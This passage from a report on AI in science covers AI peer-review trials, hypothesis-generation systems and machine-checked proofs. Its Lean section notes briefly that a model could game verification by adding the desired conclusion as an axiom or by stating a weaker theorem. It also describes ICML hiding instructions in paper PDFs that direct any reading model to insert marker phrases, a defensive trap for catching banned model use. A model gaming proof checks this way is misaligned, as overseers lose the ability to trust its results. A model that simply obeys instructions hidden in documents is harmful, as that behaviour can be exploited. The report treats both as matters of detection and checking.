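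Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. This comparison overstates the effect a little, because the system gave no feedback on some eligible reviews, mostly those that were already good. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all 22,467 eligible reviews, which is still 13 percentage points more than in the control group.

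| Outcome | Control group | Eligible for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Length of authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Length of reviewer's response, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but all of these cases came from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions. The result therefore shows that the advice was good, but it doesn't show that the average review improved that much. Greater length is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since an earlier experiment found that people rate padded reviews more highly.

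The trial added a task, commenting on thousands of reviews within hours, which no conference had the staff to do. It also augmented reviewing, because reviewers kept control of their text and scores. In a follow-up study of these reviewers, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found gains in efficiency but also concerns about fairness and accountability.

### AI and human reviews compared

A conference can also have a model write the whole review. AAAI, another large AI conference, did this for all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system reviewed them all in less than a day, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and were added to the usual human reviews.

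In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews led by 0.67 points for finding technical errors and by 0.61 for raising new points. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 47% of the committee members who responded said the AI found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because the reviews had no scores and so could not recommend rejection.

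In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 outside scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewing agent based on GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of whether the criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. However, AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than human reviewers' did, so a second AI review adds less than a second human one.

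A model may be unable to judge a paper's importance even if it can make significant criticisms of it. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting, models' ratings of correctness and clarity helped to predict publication, but their ratings of originality and importance did not improve the prediction. Similarly, in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covered 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones but, unlike the human reviewers, did not rate papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters. Human decisions are an imperfect standard, since two committees at a 2014 conference disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Still, judging originality takes tacit knowledge of the field, which models may lack.

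Models also tend to score papers higher than human reviewers do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 submissions an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and two other models gave 7.9. An editor could correct for this by lowering every score, but that would not help if the model ranked the papers wrongly.

### Rules for reviewers

Many reviewers already use AI without an official system. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were almost entirely AI-generated. Conferences have responded differently. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any AI use and holds them responsible for the output. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, allows only a model it has approved, and only for certain papers. This restriction protects confidential manuscripts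 and leaves a record of what the reviewer did.

ICML 2026 had two policies on the use of language models in peer review. The conservative one banned it altogether. The permissive one let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to assess the paper or suggest points to raise. The organisers say in ICML's *LLM Policy* that they wanted to keep human assessment, accept that many reviewers rely on AI, and respect authors who don't want a model to read their work.

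Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared the conservative and permissive policies in a randomised experiment. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved 1,686 to the conservative one and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

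Many reviewers ignored the rules, so the experiment compares policies rather than reviewing with and without AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in ways it prohibited. The real figures may be higher, since the survey was voluntary and excluded reviewers the conference had already caught.

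To catch reviewers who used language models despite a ban, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban, telling any model that read the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. The chance of even one false match among some 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. A match is much stronger evidence than a suspicious style, because it shows that someone gave the paper to a model. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the ban, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). But the method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews, and reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the model's text. Critics argue that bans mainly lead people to hide their use of models.

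### Why someone has to sign

Publishers' guidelines generally exclude AI systems from authorship and hold the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) goes further, calling for each paper to list the tasks AI did and the people who supervised them, and for journals to forbid editors and reviewers from leaving final decisions to AI.

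One reason to keep people involved in writing and review is that models make mistakes, though this will matter less as models improve. The other is that someone must answer for the mistakes that remain. An author can explain a choice, correct the record and lose standing for being careless. An editor can hear an appeal. *AI's latest casualty* argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to a person. Someone would still have to answer for reviews even if a model were more accurate than the average referee, because reviews affect careers and funding, and people who lose out are entitled to question someone about the decision. In mathematics, by contrast, software can verify a proof that nobody can explain.

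The decision rule requires a responsible person, which rules out full automation even where it is the fastest option. Suppose a methods section takes six hours to write by hand, two hours with a model and a careful check, and ten minutes with a model alone. An author who has to answer for every sentence should spend the two hours, and the task counts as augmented. If the author signs after ten minutes without reading the text, the task is automated in practice, and the signature only determines who is to blame for errors. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 77% of the disclosure statements at ICLR and 98% of those at EMNLP did not say that the authors took responsibility for the AI's work.

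### Verdicts

The distinction between checking and judging applies to both writing and reviewing. Models are already good at finding errors in a manuscript, so AI review may be most useful before submission, when authors can still fix them. ICML offered authors such feedback in 2026. Neither this feedback nor AAAI's extra review replaced a human reviewer, so both are added tasks.

| Part of the task | Verdict, December 2026 | Role of people |
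|---|---|---|
| Grammar and formatting | Automate | Read the result once |
| Translation | Augment | Check that every claim keeps its meaning and strength |
| Drafting from finished results | Augment | Check every number and reference |
| Working out an argument | By hand | Write it first, then ask a model for objections |
| Finding technical errors in a manuscript | Augment | Confirm each error and look for others |
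| Judging originality and importance | By hand | Make the assessment |
| Deciding what to publish | By hand | Give reasons and hear appeals |
| Feedback on reviewers' reports | Add | Decide which suggestions to accept |
| Extra reviews and feedback before submission | Add | Decide which criticisms matter |

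## Generating ideas and hypotheses

To generate a hypothesis, a researcher proposes several ideas, chooses one, and turns it into a question that an experiment or a dataset can answer. A biologist who wonders why a cancer drug stops working might list ten possible causes over lunch, pick one because the laboratory already has the right cells, and spend a month working out which measurement would prove it wrong.

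A language model can list a hundred causes in a minute. The value of the list depends on the other two steps, because a bad idea that gets through them takes as much work to test as a good one. Someone must also first decide that the drug is worth studying, which Zhang counts among the tasks that need the most tacit knowledge.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, announced in early 2025 and built on the company's Gemini models, covers all three steps. (The similarly named Coscientist of 2023 is a separate system for chemistry.) A scientist types in a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain leukaemia, and can add constraints or papers. Several agents then share the work:

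1. A supervisor agent turns the goal into a plan and hands out tasks.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses.
3. A reflection agent reviews each one for errors and compares it with published work.
4. A proximity agent groups hypotheses that resemble each other.
5. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time, and has the leading ones "debate" before it picks a winner.
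6. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the best ones, and the new versions join the tournament.
7. A meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep coming up, passes them back to the other agents and writes a summary for the scientist.

The agents produce their first ideas within 15 minutes and keep improving them for hours or days, according to Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article.

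The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). The winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) points, and the loser loses the same number. With K set at 32, a common value in chess, a hypothesis rated 1,200 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1,400. It would gain about 24 points for a win, while the favourite would gain about 8.

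These ratings are based on which hypotheses a model picks, not on experiments. If the model tends to pick ideas that merely sound good, a longer tournament will make the ranking more stable but no more accurate.

### Ideas rated on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested a simpler system of this kind against people. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one project proposal each. The proposals were for new ways of prompting a language model and covered seven topics, such as safety and factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It retrieved up to 120 papers per topic, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a five-round tournament.

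A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its origin, and 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring proposals from 1 to 10. There were three groups of 49 proposals: the human ones, the agent's own top choices, and a set that the paper's first author picked by hand from the agent's output.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, AI's choice | AI ideas, human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
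| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Novelty was the only measure on which the ideas the agent chose itself beat the researchers' ideas in all three of the study's statistical tests. The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average all 49 placed their idea at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

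The experiment also exposed two weaknesses in the agent. It repeated itself so much that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, although its instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas to avoid. It was also poor at judging which ideas were better. When Si and colleagues had models separate the best-rated quarter of ideas from the worst-rated quarter, the most successful model agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model did better in an earlier test that used conference submissions rewritten as proposals, where it picked the accepted one out of a pair 71.4% of the time.

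The experts had the same difficulty, agreeing with each other on only 56.1% of the proposals, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of similar conference papers. Still, the first author's choices scored higher than the agent's on all five measures, and the two lists shared only 17 proposals.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Reviewers of a proposal can only predict its results. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. The researchers chose topics they knew and received a random idea on one of them, without being told whether a human or an AI had written it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't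 know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews.

| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores on each, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

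Some of the fall is probably due to luck in the starting scores. The 24 AI ideas began at 6.00 for effectiveness, while all AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas began at 4.83, against 5.1 for the full group. Measured from the full groups' averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3, which shrinks the difference between the two declines by roughly two-fifths.

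One reason the AI ideas looked so good on paper is that the agent proposed experiments that were too expensive to run. Six of its projects called for people to judge the results, and the researchers had to use automatic scoring instead. In one of these, a reviewer had praised the plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and after the change another reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. But the main finding holds without these six projects. The larger reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see that it barely beats a simple alternative.

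Ratings given before the ideas were tested correlated only weakly with ratings given afterward on most measures, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This is a problem for any system that ranks ideas without testing them. But testing every idea is impractical, because at 103 hours each, one person would need about ten years to test the 200 distinct ideas on a single topic.

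Both studies cover a single kind of project, and the model dates from June 2024. A current model would presumably write more realistic plans, but we cannot tell from ratings of its proposals whether its ideas would keep their scores after 100 hours of work.

### Co-Scientist and Robin in the laboratory

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and a second system, Robin (Nature Asia, 2026). At the same time, Google DeepMind (2026) opened Co-Scientist to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. The evidence in both papers comes from a handful of laboratory cases.

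Several of Co-Scientist's cases concern new uses for existing drugs. It suggested candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and some of them worked on cancer cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support the claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates that passed a cell test, but not the claim that it discovered a treatment.

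In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford tested five drugs for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, on miniature livers grown from human cells. Co-Scientist had selected three of the drugs and Peltz had chosen the other two. Two of the AI's choices showed promise and neither of Peltz's did, even though more published evidence supported his. This is weak evidence that the AI chose better, because if two of the five drugs work, a random split puts both among the AI's three 30% of the time. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics pointed out that all the AI's drugs were already known to act against fibrosis, so at best the system had chosen well from known candidates.

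#### The bacterial DNA case

The most famous case comes from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, build their own shells but need a phage's tail to get into the next cell. Each tail fits only a narrow range of bacteria, yet nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in quite different species. The question was how they get there.

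Penadés's group already knew the answer but had not published it. They put the question to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked hypotheses within two days. According to the *Nature* paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with the tails of diverse phages, which matched the group's finding. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer.

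The background information given to the system, which the *Nature* paper calls "minimal", included a paper that Penadés's group had published two years earlier. The title of that paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), already contains half the answer. The group's experiments showed that the shells came from the cf-PICI and the tails from the phage, and that disabling the phage's tail genes stopped the transfer. The researchers also found related cf-PICIs in distantly related bacteria, and suggested that either the elements were very old and had evolved separately in each group of bacteria, or they had "an exceptionally broad host range". Specialists already knew about the theft of tails, which Schmidt, Faith and Secor (2023) described in *PICI thieves*, a commentary in the same journal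 issue.

*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The researchers found that infected *Klebsiella* bacteria release cf-PICI shells that contain DNA but have no tails. On their own, these shells did not carry the element into other species. When the researchers mixed them with tails from phages of another species, *E. coli*, the two joined into hybrids that could inject the DNA into any bacteria that the tails could attach to.

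| Piece of the answer | In print before the test? |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own shells and take only tails from phages | Yes |
| Related cf-PICIs live in very different bacteria | Yes |
| A broad host range might explain this | Yes, as one of two options |
| The tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can enter | Yes, textbook knowledge |
| cf-PICIs use the tails of phages from different species | No |
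| Shells leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside | No |

So a reader could have inferred the fifth row from the first four, but could not have looked it up. Penadés agrees, saying, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." The inference was less obvious than the table makes it look, because his group had assumed that the elements could only take tails from a phage in the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it did not make that assumption. The hypothesis, as worded in the *Nature* paper, also leaves out the last row, which contains most of the new biology.

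Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* contrasts the two days with the "most of a decade" that the group needed. This comparison overstates Co-Scientist's advantage, because the group's years of work included producing the 2023 paper that Co-Scientist read and doing the experiments that showed which of the possible explanations was true. Penadés also supplied a well-posed question that he knew had an answer. And we can't tell from one success how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

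The case is still worth taking seriously. Penadés, who received no funding from Google, tried several other AI systems. None of them found the answer, and some missed it even when he gave them the paper that described it. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in the group's laboratories. Such a list is useful to people who can judge which hypotheses are worth testing.

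#### Robin

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also reads experimental results and revises its hypotheses. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as combining two agents that search the literature, Crow and Falcon, with one that analyses data, Finch. The team asked it for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and named drugs that might do so. People ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data and proposed further experiments and drugs. The next round led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

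*Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes this as "fully automating the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". The system produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and analyses in the main text, but people chose the disease and did the laboratory work, and the preprint calls the approach semi-autonomous. Its claim to have "validated" a treatment is too strong, because the drug passed tests only on cells, not on patients. The study also didn't compare Robin's choices with a list of drugs chosen by eye specialists, so it cannot show that Robin chooses better than they would.

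Robin had an advantage over the agent in the prompting experiments because one cell test can compare many drugs at once. A bad suggestion therefore wastes little effort, and the ranking only has to get a few good candidates into the batch.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

None of these studies shows how scientists' working days change when a model takes over proposing ideas. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which seemed to show this for about six months. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company, who supposedly received, in randomly timed waves, an AI tool for designing new materials.

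In the reported results, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The tool automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and people spent the freed time judging the candidates it proposed. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, but the bottom third gained little, apparently because they could not tell good candidates from bad ones.

In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy. The paper's numbers can't be used as evidence either way, and anything written before that date that relies on them needs to be rechecked.

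Setting the paper aside also means setting aside three findings. It was the only large study to report, with random timing and in a working laboratory, that AI moves scientists from proposing ideas to judging them. It also gave a figure for how much more they discover as a result, and linked each scientist's gain to skill at judging. All three findings remain plausible, and the hand-picked proposals in the 2024 experiment fit the last one, but that experiment involved one person choosing from one agent's output. Records of how scientists divide the work of finding ideas with ChatGPT can fill part of the gap, though they don't show how many discoveries follow.

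### A narrower range of topics

A tool can give each scientist better ideas and still leave science as a whole with fewer different ideas. Suppose 100 laboratories each pick an idea at random from a pool of 200. On average, they will test about 79 different ideas. If each laboratory instead picks one of the ten ideas that a model ranks highest, they will test at most ten, even if each idea is better than the one the laboratory would have picked alone.

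In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans examined whether AI narrows the focus of science. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

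To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculated how widely a sample of papers spread out. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI study also engaged with each other 22% less than papers that built on the same non-AI study. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, where it automates established work, and away from new questions.

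Because the data cover several eras of AI, they mostly concern models that classify or predict, so the result cannot be attributed to chatbots that suggest ideas. AI papers also share some technical vocabulary, which may make their subjects look more alike than they are. Even with a smaller spread of topics per sample, the total number of topics science covers can still grow if AI lets people write many more papers.

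By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty, one of them based on new combinations of existing knowledge, and were cited more in both the short and long term. The results depended on how researchers used AI, and work that adapted it creatively to a field stood out for novelty and impact. Kusumegi and colleagues likewise found that researchers who adopted language models cited works that were slightly less well known.

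These findings are compatible because a paper's novelty depends on earlier work, while the spread of topics depends on what other researchers are doing at the same time. A thousand teams could apply the same new method to the same protein database, and each paper would combine things that no earlier work had combined. All of this evidence is correlational, and a difference of less than 5% is small. The 3,800 repeated ideas per topic in the 2024 experiment are a more direct cause for concern about language models, although they came from one model given one set of instructions. Scientists can protect themselves with little effort by writing down their own ideas before they read the model's.

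### Verdicts

Proposing ideas is ready for automation, because a model can list them with almost no effort and people can ignore the bad ones. Choosing among them is harder. In 2024, models did little better than guessing, and experts were not much better. Where a quick test can sort the candidates, as in Robin's cell experiments, a laboratory can let the model choose what goes into the first round. If each test takes 100 hours, a longer list mainly adds to the backlog of untested hypotheses, so someone who knows the field should make the choice and take responsibility for it.

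Co-Scientist and Robin write plans for experiments, so a model can do much of the third step too. But the proposals that called for unaffordable studies show that a person who knows the budget, equipment and available volunteers still has to revise the plan.

| Part of the task | Verdict, December 2026 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | By hand | Decide what is worth knowing |
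| Proposing many ideas | Automate | Write down their own first, then skim the model's |
| Checking whether an idea is new | Augment | Read the closest earlier papers |
| Choosing ideas when tests are cheap | Automate | Set the size of the batch and look at the results |
| Choosing ideas when tests are expensive | Augment | Make the choice, with the model's objections at hand |
| Turning an idea into a testable question | Augment | Cut the plan to what the laboratory can do |
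| Searching scattered papers for overlooked links | Add | Check that the link is new, then test it |

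## Mathematical proof and exact calculation

Testing a hypothesis can take a laboratory weeks, but a computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes or hours if someone writes it in a formal language. Mathematicians write most proofs in prose and formulas instead, leave out steps that a specialist can fill in, and rely on referees to find the gaps. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on these problems "is hard to establish without expert review". A wrong proof from a good model looks much like a right one, so it takes as long to review.

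### What a proof assistant verifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Most mathematicians prefer Lean, partly because its library, Mathlib, already holds a large body of verified mathematics (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

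Translating a proof into Lean, or formalising it, used to take so much work that few mathematicians did it. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, was still formalising a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when an internal Anthropic model finished formalising a proof of the theorem in September 2026. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the model followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument. The theorem was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 to formalise. People had found and explained the proof, and the model translated it. Taylor now formalises new papers with AI and has published instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model.

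When a model writes the Lean code, readers need to do some tests before they trust it, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. The tests come down to four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it should? A model could cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.
4. Does a second kernel agree? Lean's own kernel has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through.

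Software can answer the last three questions, but the first needs someone who knows the mathematics. For example, Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Suppose a formal version lists the 100 points without requiring them to be different. A model can then put 50 points on one spot and 50 on another, one unit away, and get 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not answer Erdős's question.

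Mismatches of this kind may be more common than faults in the kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a post on a personal website, applies the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. This evidence comes from one small site, though its owners had good reason to describe their theorems correctly.

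Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or worth proving. It accepts a valid proof that some 40-digit number is divisible by seven, just as it accepts a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### 722 manuscripts in one release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so about 9% led to a published result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computing power as about three hours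 of ChatGPT Pro.

Failing on nine problems out of ten does little harm if a quick test can reject the failures. Lean provides one, but only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and some of that code covers only part of the paper. Xena, as quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), puts the number of results with code at 290 and estimates that for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "includes Lean code" next to a famous conjecture could easily assume that it did.

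A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the incorrect step, but a specialist reading for the main ideas can miss a wrong sign.

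Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn within a day, but that is not the error rate. Nearly 400 manuscripts have no Lean code. If a specialist needed a week to check each one, checking them all would take about eight years. OpenAI is adding more formal proofs as the model completes them, which will reduce this work. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's mathematical advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

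### Who did what on the unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. In a large grid with unit spacing, a typical point has four neighbours at distance one. If the spacing shrinks to a fifth of a unit, a typical point has twelve, because a point three spacings across and four up is also five spacings away. Bigger grids with finer spacing can give each point more neighbours, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, for every ε > 0, the number of pairs one unit apart among n points stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. To disprove this, the model had to show that for some fixed ε there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit.

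People had asked the question, guessed the answer and shown over nearly 80 years how hard it was to settle. OpenAI's staff included it in a set of Erdős problems that they used to test a new model, and the model found the proof. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose and that nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The staff could easily choose a worthwhile problem because Erdős and others had left a long list of them. Mathematicians built up that list over decades, and a model that solves hundreds of problems at a time will use it up much faster than people have added to it.

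Someone also has to check whether a solution is new. In October 2025, some OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. They faced a backlash when it emerged that the model had instead done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had already published.

The division of labour was clearer for ten further results in August 2026, when people worked mainly on the exposition. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. By October the model was writing the manuscripts too, and OpenAI promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

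### A nine-loop calculation

Many results in theoretical physics are long calculations rather than proofs, and physicists can check them by calculating the same quantity with a different method. A scattering amplitude gives the probability of each possible outcome when particles collide. Physicists compute it as a series of corrections called loops, each much harder to calculate than the last, and most calculations stop at two or three loops. In planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified model that physicists use to test methods, Lance Dixon's group at Stanford extended the calculation of the six-particle amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

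Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in the field, challenged AI companies in August 2026 to solve one of its open problems with computing power that an ordinary academic could afford. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), he explains that he wanted a problem that was hard to compute because the difficulty of a calculation is easier to judge beforehand than the difficulty of finding a new idea. Before the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had calculated the nine-loop amplitude.

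They had used a public model, Claude Fable 5.1, according to Zhang Mengran's 2026 article *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* in *Science and Technology Daily*. They described the problem in one sentence and then only asked for a progress report every few hours. Claude ran for several days and used Dixon's "bootstrap" method, which starts with a general formula with many unknown coefficients and uses the laws of physics to determine them.

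As a toy version, suppose the answer has the form f(x) = a + bx + cx², and the theory requires that f(0) = 0 and f(x) = f(1 − x). The first condition gives a = 0 and the second gives c = −b, so f(x) = bx(1 − x). If an earlier calculation gave f(1/2) = 1, then b = 4. Anyone who knows from another source that f(1/4) = 3/4 can check the answer against that value, which was not used to find it.

At nine loops the answer has more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Claude calculated them by two different routes, each costing $1,000 to $2,000, and the results matched for every coefficient. Because the same model followed both routes, a misunderstanding of the theory could in principle have affected both. Dixon's independent verification is therefore stronger evidence, and the files are public.

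The evidence for how little help Claude received is weaker. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a post on his blog 4 gravitons, von Hippel discloses that Anthropic paid him for the article and that he has not seen the logs. He found Anthropic's account plausible, and other physicists can test it by trying similar problems with the same model. He also points out that the calculation followed "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers", and that another group obtained most of the result around the same time with much less AI help. The case shows that a model can carry out a long, known method almost alone, but not that it can invent one. The calculation was also cheap compared with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which von Hippel says cost $15 million.

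A model can use a known method to reach a new result. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) described how Claude finished a calculation that physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier but never solved, so the question again came from people.

### Problems that suit the model

In March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, described writing a physics paper with Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year. It took more than 110 drafts, and Claude was "sloppy enough" that only a specialist could judge its accuracy. Schwartz later stopped trying to make Claude work like a graduate student and let it find problems that suited it, as he describes in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026).

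This led Schwartz to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in unrelated sciences, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Few people know enough about that many subjects to do this search, so it is an added task. But many of the connections were correct but uninteresting, and Schwartz had to bring in experts from each field to steer the work towards questions their colleagues cared about. This is one person's account, with no count of how many connections proved useful, but it suggests that being able to check answers does not help much in choosing which questions to ask.

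### Solved problems and understood ones

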